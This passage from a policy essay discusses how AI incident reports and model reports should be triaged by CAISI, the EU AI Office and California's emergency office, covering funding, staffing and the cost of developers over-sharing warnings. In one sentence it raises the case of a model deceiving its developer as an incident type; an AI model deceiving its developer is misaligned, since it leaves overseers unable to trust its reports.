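| AI Office | Model Reports, updates and incident reports | Continuing harm, then new or changed arguments that a risk is acceptable | Sections that have not changed |
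| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports, internal-use summaries and tips from the public | People still in danger, then weaknesses that other companies may share | Resolved incidents with no wider lesson |

CAISI has to be especially selective because its $10 million in yearly funding has not grown since fiscal 2024, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports. IFP puts CAISI's yearly funding at about $15 million by including half of a two-year government loan. That would pay for at most 43 technical employees at IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year each, including overheads, with nothing left for computing.

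IFP estimates that a basic version of the center would need $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. Its method implies that about $5.7 million of the larger budget would go to computing. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in credits, so the larger computing budget would pay for about 14 analyses of that size and the smaller one for four. IFP is arguing for more funding, so its estimates may be too high, but Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill that would give the center $20 million, thinks it needs about $100 million.

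More money would not solve all of the center's problems. The Associated Press reported in November that the center had no permanent leader and that the head of its parent institute was also its acting director, so a developer should know which technical staff to call with an urgent finding. Money also would not bring back the center's public reports. Officials stopped them in June while the government carried out Order 14409, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The center kept testing, but a hospital supplier can't use the results if they are only shared within the government.

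The AI Office has legal powers that CAISI lacks, so its usefulness depends more on whether it has enough experts to read what it receives. If ten companies each file three new Model Reports and two updates a year, and each of these 50 filings takes an expert four weeks, the office needs four or five people just to read them. That workload is manageable on average, but several companies may launch models in the same week, and a biologist can't assess a cybersecurity test. The office should have outside experts under contract before busy periods, and developers can help by marking every change since the previous report.

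California's office already handles emergencies, but judging whether a model deceived its developer takes different skills. *Trust but Verify* lists how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks. If the office has no AI specialist on duty, an emergency officer should at least be able to reach one at any hour.

The public can't request the incident reports (CalMatters, 2025), so the office's annual summaries, due from 2027, will be the main public evidence of whether it can use what it receives. Each summary should give the number of reports, how many led to a warning or another action, and the median time between receiving a report and acting on it. None of these figures would identify a company.

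### Detecting over-sharing

A developer that is unsure what a recipient needs may send everything to be safe. Reviewing it all takes the recipient time. Suppose a company receives 40 warnings a month from other developers and spends half an hour on each. If two are useful and each saves 30 hours of searching, the company spends 20 hours to save 60. If it receives 200 warnings and still only two are useful, it spends 100 hours to save 60. Its engineers will probably start skimming and may miss the two useful ones.

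Recipients who can't use everything they receive may take longer to acknowledge urgent notices, ask questions that the report already answers, or stop opening attachments. The developer can look for these signs, and can also ask each recipient every few months which items they used. It can then offer the unused items only on request for a trial period. If nobody asks for an item, the developer can probably stop sending it.

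This doesn't work for warnings, because a recipient who has never heard of a flaw can't ask about it. A developer may also want an excuse to send less, so it should make each cut only with the recipient's agreement. The law may require some items even if nobody reads them.

A developer can also hide a bad result, even without meaning to, by surrounding it with hundreds of pages of good ones. To check for this, the developer can give someone outside the project ten minutes to find the worst result in the report. If that person can't find it, the result should be moved to the first page.
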